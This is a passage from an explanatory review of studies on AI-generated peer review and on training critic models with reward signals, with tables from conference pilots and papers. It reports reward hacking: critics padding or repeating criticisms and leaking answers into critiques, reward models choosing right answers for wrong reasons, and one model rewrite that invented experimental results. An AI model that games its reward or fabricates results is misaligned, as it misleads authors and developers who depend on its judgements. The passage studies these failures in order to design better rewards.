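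The models also reused questions across papers. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, and that question could go to almost any author. But the models wrote all these reviews from the same instructions, which probably explains much of the repetition. Among real ICLR reviews that a detector flagged as entirely AI-generated, the most common phrase appeared in only 0.8%, and those reviews were only slightly more similar to each other than the rest were.

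### A review for every paper at a conference

The AAAI-26 conference tried model reviews on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review phase in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it. The conference labelled these reviews as AI-generated and used them alongside at least two human reviews per paper. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation.

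Authors and conference committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. The table shows the largest advantages and the three criteria on which AI reviews did worse.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
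| Raises points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thorough overall | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Of those asked, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. The most frequent complaint about the AI reviews in the written comments was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

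People chose whether to answer, and they knew which reviews came from the system. Authors viewed the system more favourably than committee members did. One possible reason is that AI reviews could not recommend rejection. At NeurIPS, human reviewers had lost a lot of goodwill among authors by recommending it.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of published papers, each with one planted error. Given a single request for a review, the model caught 43% of the errors, while the full system caught 64%. The model therefore missed some errors because of the way it worked, not because it couldn't find them.

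The model's review also left out some errors that its analysis had found. Of 154 errors concerning a paper's significance, the stage devoted to significance caught 82, but the finished review mentioned only 69, so at least 13 were found and not reported. The system was combining five analyses into one review and may have dropped these points or judged them too weak, so politeness is an unlikely cause.

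Tests that plant errors in a paper don't measure how often a reviewer objects to parts that are sound. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) points out that evaluations seldom measure these false alarms or test whether reviewers catch serious errors more often than minor ones.

### Comparisons with paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both usually chose the AI review over the human one.

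In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Li (2026) objects that an AI judge may favour a review that reflects its own way of thinking, and that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. This concern is serious because padding alone led even experts to rate reviews higher in the NeurIPS experiment. But the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study had the expertise to check each criticism and still preferred GPT-5.2's criticisms on average.

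Authors' opinions of model reviews are mixed. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, as one would expect if the models had learned delivery better than content. AAAI-26 authors favoured the AI reviews on most criteria. King and Worthington mention a similar conflict between two journal studies. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and papers, so the results may all be correct.

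### When a review raises 36 concerns

Models tend to write a lot when given no limit. Żurawicki and colleagues asked five models to review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, with one request per review. For the 2025 papers, they counted the separate strengths and weaknesses in each review and measured the share of the human reviewers' points that the model also raised.

| Reviewer | Strengths | Weaknesses | Human strengths covered | Human weaknesses covered |
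|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.74 | 5.58 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 7.71 | 10.22 | 94% | 93% |
| Gemma | 6.66 | 7.06 | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen | 6.08 | 6.93 | 89% | 84% |
| DeepSeek | 5.19 | 4.33 | 92% | 70% |
| OpenReviewer | 4.03 | 6.25 | 78% | 73% |

All five models listed more strengths than people did, and all except DeepSeek also listed more weaknesses. GPT-5 listed about twice as many of each as people did. DeepSeek's reviews come closest to softened feedback, with more praise and fewer objections than people gave.

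OpenReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews, wrote the reviews closest to human ones in reading difficulty, but it covered fewer of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified than GPT-5, Qwen or Gemma did. GPT-5 covered the most, though its prose was much harder to read than a typical human review. OpenReviewer's small size may partly explain its lower coverage, but the pattern fits the view in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) that fine-tuning mainly teaches the style and structure of a review. Some developers have therefore turned to other signals, such as authors' responses, which GoodPoint uses.

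The 93% figure for GPT-5 probably overstates how often it made the same criticism as a person. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues tested the same model on 50 submissions to ICLR 2026 and found that it covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified. Much of the difference may come from how strictly each study matched criticisms, since two reviewers can object to different things about the same experiment.

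In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human ones 454. A single human reviewer covered only 27% of the weaknesses that the other reviewers raised, so GPT-5 was far ahead. To remove the effect of length, the researchers considered only K weaknesses from each review, where K is the number that one human reviewer typically raised for that paper. They averaged the coverage over every possible choice of K. If a review has N weaknesses and m of them match a particular human objection, that objection counts for

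1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model raises 30 weaknesses, a person typically raises 6, and one of the model's 30 matches the person's main objection. The match then counts for 1 − 24/30, or 0.2. With this adjustment, GPT-5's coverage was about the same as a human reviewer's, a bigger effect than length had in FOXGLOVE's comparison of essay comments.

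The adjustment is like having an author read six of the 30 points, chosen at random. It removes the advantage of having more points but ignores their order, so a model gets no credit for putting its most serious objections first.

GPT-5 found serious problems more often than minor ones. It covered 46% of the human concerns that another model classed as essential, 34% of those classed as recommended and 12% of those classed as minor. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that one model raised 27% of all human criticisms, but 36% of those that had passed all three tests. These results are evidence against the idea that models only nitpick. The other two models in Fichtl and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, each covered only about a quarter of the essential concerns.

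The important objections may therefore be in the review but hard to pick out. A review of the café note in this style might say that the note doesn't define sales, doesn't say how many customers took a card, omits the opening hours, doesn't compare December with the previous December, leaves out the cost of the discounts and cites no research on loyalty schemes. The review includes the seasonal objection, so it meets the priority criterion. But that objection is fourth of six, and nothing marks it as the one that undermines the note's only claim. An owner with little time might define sales and add the opening hours without addressing the seasonal objection.

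Li describes seeing AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper, and worries about conference authors, who may have to reply to each one. GPT-5 attached a recommendation to every weakness it raised, while people did so for 69% of theirs. This makes the feedback look more actionable, but the models asked for new experiments or analyses more often than people did, and these can take weeks and may not be worth doing for a minor concern.

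### Critical reviews with generous scores

Models often give papers much higher scores than the weaknesses they list would suggest. On the 50 ICLR papers, GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.8 and Llama and Qwen each gave 7.9, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Baumann and colleagues also found inflated scores on their 60 papers, where GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, again against 4.3 for people. A person who found many serious faults in a paper would normally give it a low score. Either the models don't weigh their objections that way, or they give high scores whatever they find.

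Inflated scores can still be useful if they rank the papers well. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human scores, so it could distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones to some extent. Llama's and Qwen's scores were almost unrelated to the human scores. Llama's average score was 8.03 for rejected papers and 8.00 for accepted ones.

Baumann and colleagues tested how well real scores predicted which papers ICLR 2026 accepted. They compared human scores with scores from reviews that the detector had flagged as wholly AI-generated. Their measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Ties count as half, and guessing would give 0.5.

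| Papers included | Human scores | AI-review scores | All scores together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind (8,015) | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two reviews of each kind (1,850) | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Human scores were better predictors than AI scores, but the gap narrowed from 0.112 to 0.047 when each paper had at least two reviews of each kind, so some of the original gap probably came from having fewer AI reviews to average.

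The test doesn't show which scores were more accurate. The people who made the decisions could see the reviews and may have given less weight to those that looked machine-written. The reviewers who submitted AI-generated text may have chosen the scores themselves. A score can also predict the decision correctly even if the review named the wrong fault.

Help from a language model may make human reviews longer without changing their verdicts much. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers to either a policy allowing limited use of language models or a ban. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, but scores and decisions hardly differed. The experiment may understate the effect, because 22.5% of survey respondents under the ban admitted to using a model anyway.

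Models' scores also depend on how a paper is written. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite 60 papers in response to an AI review, without doing any new research. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, averaged over several combinations of models and instructions. Clearer writing can deserve a higher score, but the researchers inspected five of the papers whose scores had risen most clearly and found mainly changes of style. One rewrite had added an experiment with invented results.

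## Training critics on whether their criticism is right and useful

A model trained to copy critiques is rewarded for resembling its examples, including their tone. A developer can instead reward a critic for being right and useful. The critic gives a verdict on a piece of work, a second model revises the work using the critique, and a computer checks both the verdict and the revision. Most of the experiments use mathematics or code because a computer can check the results. The critic gets no reward for a compliment or a hedge unless it improves the verdict or the revision.

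### Rewarding the verdict and the revision

Tang and colleagues took the mathematics critics that fine-tuning had left with better verdicts but vague advice, and trained them further by reinforcement learning. The reward for a critique has two parts:

reward = V + λU

V is 1 if the critic's verdict on the solution is correct, and 0 otherwise. If the solution is wrong and the critic says so, the model that wrote it makes eight new attempts using the critique, and U is the share of those attempts that are correct. Otherwise U is 0. λ sets how much U counts toward the score. The critic writes eight critiques of each solution, and training makes those that score above the average of the eight more likely.

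Suppose a computer could check revisions of the café note in the same way, with λ set to 1. A vague comment that the November comparison has a problem gives the right verdict, but perhaps only one revision in eight would fix the problem, for a score of 1.125. Feedback B might lead to seven good revisions out of eight and score 1.875. Feedback A, which calls the note promising, would score 0.

Producing the revisions takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues trained for 600 steps on the verdict alone and then for 300 steps on both parts. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B's answers were correct after one round of criticism and revision.

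| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning, verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Some of the last improvement comes from longer training. When Tang and colleagues used the verdict reward in the second phase as well, the AIME 2025 result was 19.6%, so the reward for useful advice accounts for about 1.6 of the final 2.7 points. With the distilled model, which already reasoned at length, that reward added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets.

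The verdict reward improved the revisions. Better verdicts help directly, because correct solutions are left alone and wrong ones are sent back. The reward also seems to have made the critic search harder for errors. The Qwen2.5 critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 over the whole of reinforcement learning. Although Tang and colleagues never told it where the errors were, it scored 68.0 on a separate test of locating the faulty step in a solution, compared with 49.7 for the same model without any training as a critic. It had therefore learned more than how to judge whether a solution was correct.

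This reward still has a tilt towards finding fault. Suppose the critic puts the probability that a solution is wrong at p, and expects a share s of the revisions to succeed. Rejecting the solution earns p(1 + λs) on average, and accepting it earns 1 − p, so rejecting earns more whenever

p > 1 / (2 + λs)

With λ at 1 and s at 0.5, the threshold is 0.4. A critic that maximised its reward would therefore reject some solutions that it rated 60% likely to be correct. The critic could also raise U by solving the problem itself and putting the answer in the critique. Before fine-tuning, Tang and colleagues removed examples that risked this, but the reward formula does not penalise it.

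### Rewarding improvement alone

One way to train a critic is to reward it when its criticism leads to better work, without separately rewarding it for judging the work correctly. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, did this for computer code with a method called CTRL. They first fine-tuned a critic on critiques written by a model that could see the program's test results. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 if it didn't. The critic itself was not shown any test results.

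The table shows results on a set of competition problems. The last two columns give the share of all problems on which a revision fixed a wrong program and the share on which it broke a correct one.

| Critic | Correct programs | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| The programming model itself | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuned critic | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |

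The fine-tuned critic fixed more programs than the untrained one, but it also broke more correct ones, so the training brought no net gain on average. With reinforcement learning, the critic fixed more programs and broke fewer. It did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results, and three rounds of its criticism raised the share of correct programs to 15.2%.

Spoiling correct programs matters more as the rounds add up. If each round repairs a fraction f of the wrong programs and spoils a fraction b of the correct ones, the share of correct programs eventually settles at f / (f + b). Xie and colleagues simulated a strong critic with f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and a weak one with f = 0.15 and b = 0.3. By this formula, the share would settle at 75% with the strong critic and 33% with the weak one.

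The critic's verdicts, however, hardly improved during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning had raised the critic's score from 61.2 to 68.6 on a 100-point measure of how well it told working programs from faulty ones, but reinforcement learning raised the score only to 69.1.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked into why. It trained models to critique answers to school mathematics problems, using three versions of the improvement reward. Rewarding either a correct revision or the change in correctness produced overcautious critics, which rarely spoiled right answers but repaired few wrong ones. The third version gave 1 for repairing a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one, and it produced an aggressive critic that repaired more and spoiled more. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other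 kind. In the café example, the cautious critic would tell most owners that their notes were fine, while the aggressive one would tell an owner who had already used last December's figures to find a new comparison.

Their remedy resembles Tang and colleagues' schedule. They first reward the critic for its verdict. In the second stage, they reward it for the revision, keep a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalize it for drifting from the first-stage critic. The table compares the results on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The CTRL results come from their own run of it.

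| Critic | Correct verdicts (3B model) | Correct after revision (3B) | Correct verdicts (7B model) | Correct after revision (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | – | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 66.5% | 44.2% | 67.6% | 51.8% |
| CTRL | 69.3% | 46.1% | 71.4% | 53.9% |
| Verdict first, then both | 82.8% | 48.6% | 85.2% | 58.4% |

With the smaller model, verdicts were 13.5 points more accurate than with CTRL, but final answers were only 2.5 points more accurate. A correct verdict is of limited use to an author or model that can't fix the mistakes.

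An improvement reward can also go to a critique that didn't cause the improvement. A model will sometimes succeed just by trying again, so a critique like "check every step carefully" could be rewarded whenever the second attempt happened to go well. Developers can measure this effect by having the model revise after an empty or generic critique. The risk looks small for Qwen2.5-14B, which gained only 0.1 points on AIME 2025 when it revised after criticising itself.

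### Catching faults and inventing them

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4-generation model from OpenAI that critiques code. It was an earlier attempt to reward content, and it relied on human raters. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them, so raters comparing critiques of that code could tell, without finding the bug themselves, when a critique had missed it. This addresses pairs where neither critique names the main fault and a rater would otherwise choose the friendlier one.

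On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than people paid to review code. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI could adjust how many passages CriticGPT criticised, but at settings where it caught more bugs, it also made more false reports. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

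Better critics can improve both rates, but any critic that is sometimes unsure has to decide which suspicions to report. Suppose a developer gives a critic 1 point for each real fault it reports and takes away c points for each invented one. Reporting a suspicion that has probability p of being right then earns more than silence whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty c is 0.25, the critic should report any criticism it rates at least 20% likely to be right, and if c is 4, the threshold rises to 80%. A low penalty makes sense for the café owner, who can check last December's takings in a few minutes. A scientist who might spend a month on an unnecessary experiment needs a higher one.

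### Stories, where there is no answer key

Stories can't be checked by running tests, so Stahl and colleagues trained three small reward models to predict human ratings of feedback's priority, specificity and actionability, using the ratings from Rashkin and colleagues' study of story feedback. On held-out feedback, the predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. It makes sense that priority was the hardest to predict, because that requires identifying the story's worst fault.

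They then trained several language models to write feedback, with the average of the three scores as the reward. This training requires no example critiques and no human ratings of the stories it uses. They also trained variants of one model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with only one or two of the scores as the reward. Their five readers used 1-to-5 scales to rate feedback from two of the trained versions, Gemma before this training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

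| | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructiveness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |
| Gemma before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Gemma, actionability reward only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

The variant trained only on actionability did best on everything, including priority, probably because advice that would greatly improve a story usually has to address its worst fault. The wording of the rating question may also have helped, since the reward model learned from ratings of whether following the feedback would make the story better. The five readers rated actionability more loosely, by whether the feedback gave the author a clear way forward.

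The version trained on all three rewards shows that the priority score can be misleading. On Rashkin and colleagues' stories, the reward model's average score for priority rose from 0.67 to 0.93 during training, and it rose by at least 0.16 on the two other story collections. But the ratings from readers, who judged feedback on all three collections, barely changed, from 4.23 to 4.24. Gemma's rating was already high before training, but the actionability variant reached 4.45, so there was room to improve. The model had therefore mostly learned to write criticism that this reward model scored as important.

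Stahl and colleagues also had three larger language models compare the feedback in pairs. Among eight versions of Gemma, including the untrained one, the judges ranked the actionability-only variant first on all three story collections. Although Stahl and colleagues had told the judges to consider whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest issue, the judges ranked the priority-only variant last on Rashkin and colleagues' stories and on a collection of longer amateur fiction, and third from last on a collection of moral tales.

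The judges may undervalue priority, perhaps because they can't tell which fault is the biggest and judge by how usable the advice looks instead. Or they may have been right that the priority-only variant's feedback was worse, because the variant had learned to satisfy a poor measure of priority. No people rated that variant, so the study can't settle this, though the readers' unchanged ratings of the three-reward version favour the second explanation. But the judges are not a reliable guide to priority, since their choices correlated at only 0.34 with the readers' ratings of it. The readers cared about priority, which was almost as closely related to their overall ratings as actionability was.

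A developer who followed the judges might drop the reward for priority. On this evidence, that would improve the feedback, but only because the available measure of priority is weak. The evidence doesn't show that authors can do without hearing about the main fault.

A model could also game the other two scores. It could appear specific by repeating the characters' names, and actionable by giving exact instructions for fixing a fault the story doesn't have. Stahl and colleagues point out that only 2.8% of the feedback from their approach received the worst overall rating, compared with 3.9% for Gemma before training, but they accept that this doesn't replace checking whether a criticism is true. The readers were also predicting whether the advice would help, since nobody revised the stories.

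### Learning from authors' replies

Scientific conferences such as ICLR publish authors' replies to reviewers, which often show whether a criticism was useful. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) collected reviews and replies for about 19,000 ICLR papers and used GPT-4.1 to match each criticism with the authors' response. They counted a criticism as successful if the authors agreed with it and promised either to revise the paper or to take up the point in future work.

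They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the successful criticisms only. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on comparisons, with two kinds of pairs. In one, the better set of feedback contained more criticisms that authors had accepted. In the other, the worse version was a good criticism that a model had deliberately made generic, vague, inaccurate, inessential or blunt. The first four flaws affect content and the last affects delivery, so the model was still learning tone, but most of the contrasts were about something else.

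Fine-tuning alone clearly changed which faults the model raised. Mun and colleagues compared its criticisms with successful ones that at least two human reviewers had raised independently. They drew five points at random from each model's review, and fine-tuning increased the share that matched from 6.9% to 13.8%, slightly above GPT-5.2's 13.0%. The fine-tuned model wrote about four points per paper, while GPT-5.2 and the original Qwen model wrote about 21, so a random sample of theirs was more likely to miss the important ones. GPT-5.2 still covered more of what the reviewers had agreed on. Imitation can therefore teach a model something about which faults matter most if developers choose examples whose criticism held up.

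Another model predicted how authors would respond to the feedback. By this measure, the success rate rose from 8.0% to 14.7% after both stages of training. Mun and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 83.7%, but GPT-5.2 reached 45.8% without the training. The researchers also asked 13 authors to judge feedback on their own papers.

| | Author agreed | Author would act on it | Average helpfulness |
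|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.5% | 32.3% | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 58.1% | 40.3% | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 56.9% | 3.40 |

Each row is based on 62 to 65 comments. Training improved helpfulness by more than chance would easily produce, but the gains in agreement and action could easily be due to chance.

Authors' replies are a better signal than a thumbs-up, because authors know the work well and have had time to think. But they are also trying to get a paper accepted. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that deadlines, custom and the incentives of replying to reviewers all shape what authors say. Agreeing to a small request is easy, and promising future work is even easier, but authors have every reason to contest a criticism that would get the paper rejected. Similarly, the café owner might agree to say more about the customers, as A suggests, but argue with C about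 December. A model trained on that exchange would learn to write criticism like A. Checking the revised paper, or asking an expert who has no stake in it, would make the signal harder to distort.

### Using human critiques to check a verdict's reasons

Some newer reward models write a short critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually reward them for choosing the answer that people preferred, but random guessing would be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that correct choices often came with bad reasons. The critique did not match the main points that people had made in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

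In one example, a reward model compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and picks the right one for its structure and "comprehensive approach". The human critic had picked the same answer because the other contained historical errors. Rewarding the model only for its choice would strengthen its tendency to praise structure.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a bonus when the choice is correct and the critique makes substantially the same main points as a human critique. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when simply asked whether a critique was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with the human ones. For comparisons without a written human critique, they train another model to predict the bonus.

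A reward model trained only on its choices used words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while one trained with the bonus used "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often. With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy over seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (Wang and colleagues report the second figure as 64.8%, but their seven scores average 63.4%.) When another model used the critiques to revise programs, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct, compared with 82.3% for critiques from the model trained only on its choices.

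Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn each human critique into a checklist. A model learns to write such lists for new comparisons too, and another marks each item as matched, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique. If m items match, u are missing and e are misstated, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

For the café note, a checklist might contain the yearly rise in December, the unsupported claim about cause and the comparison with last December. A critique that covers two items and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.80. If it covers two and gets the third wrong, it scores 4/6, or 0.67, so a misstatement lowers the score more than an omission. The score counts only when the choice is correct.

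Li and colleagues also tested plain imitation of the human critiques. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, most of which Wang and colleagues also used.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating 12,000 human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding correct choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Checklists from human critiques | 69.2% | 70.3% |

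Imitation made the smaller model slightly worse. The table is not a fair test of imitation alone, because the other methods learned from 60,000 comparisons. Another method used only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques. It rewarded both the choice and agreement with the human reasons, and reached 65.9% and 66.6%. The same human comments were therefore more useful for checking content than as text to copy, though part of that advantage must come from rewarding the choice. Wang and colleagues' bonus made little difference to accuracy in this retest, so the benefit of human critiques seems to depend on how a developer uses them.

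The checklists can also help when every attempt is wrong and reinforcement learning would otherwise have no correct response to reinforce. Li and colleagues then show the reward model one of its failed critiques, along with the checklist items it missed or misstated, and let it try again without revealing which answer people preferred. If the new choice is correct, training reinforces it as a response to the original request. In the café example, this would mean pointing out the missing comparison with last December and letting the critic work out what it implies about the owner's claim.

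Both methods can be gamed, and Wang and colleagues observed this in theirs. When they rewarded a critique for covering as many of the human points as possible, the reward model produced large numbers of criticisms. They switched to a score that also penalised extra points, but late in training the reward model began repeating the same criticism, so they had to tell the checking model to look for repetition. Li and colleagues' formula counts only the items on the checklist, so it doesn't penalise an invented fault that isn't on the list. Even with their full method, about 17% of the Gemma model's correct choices came with unreliable reasons, compared with 26% when they removed the checklist score from the reward.
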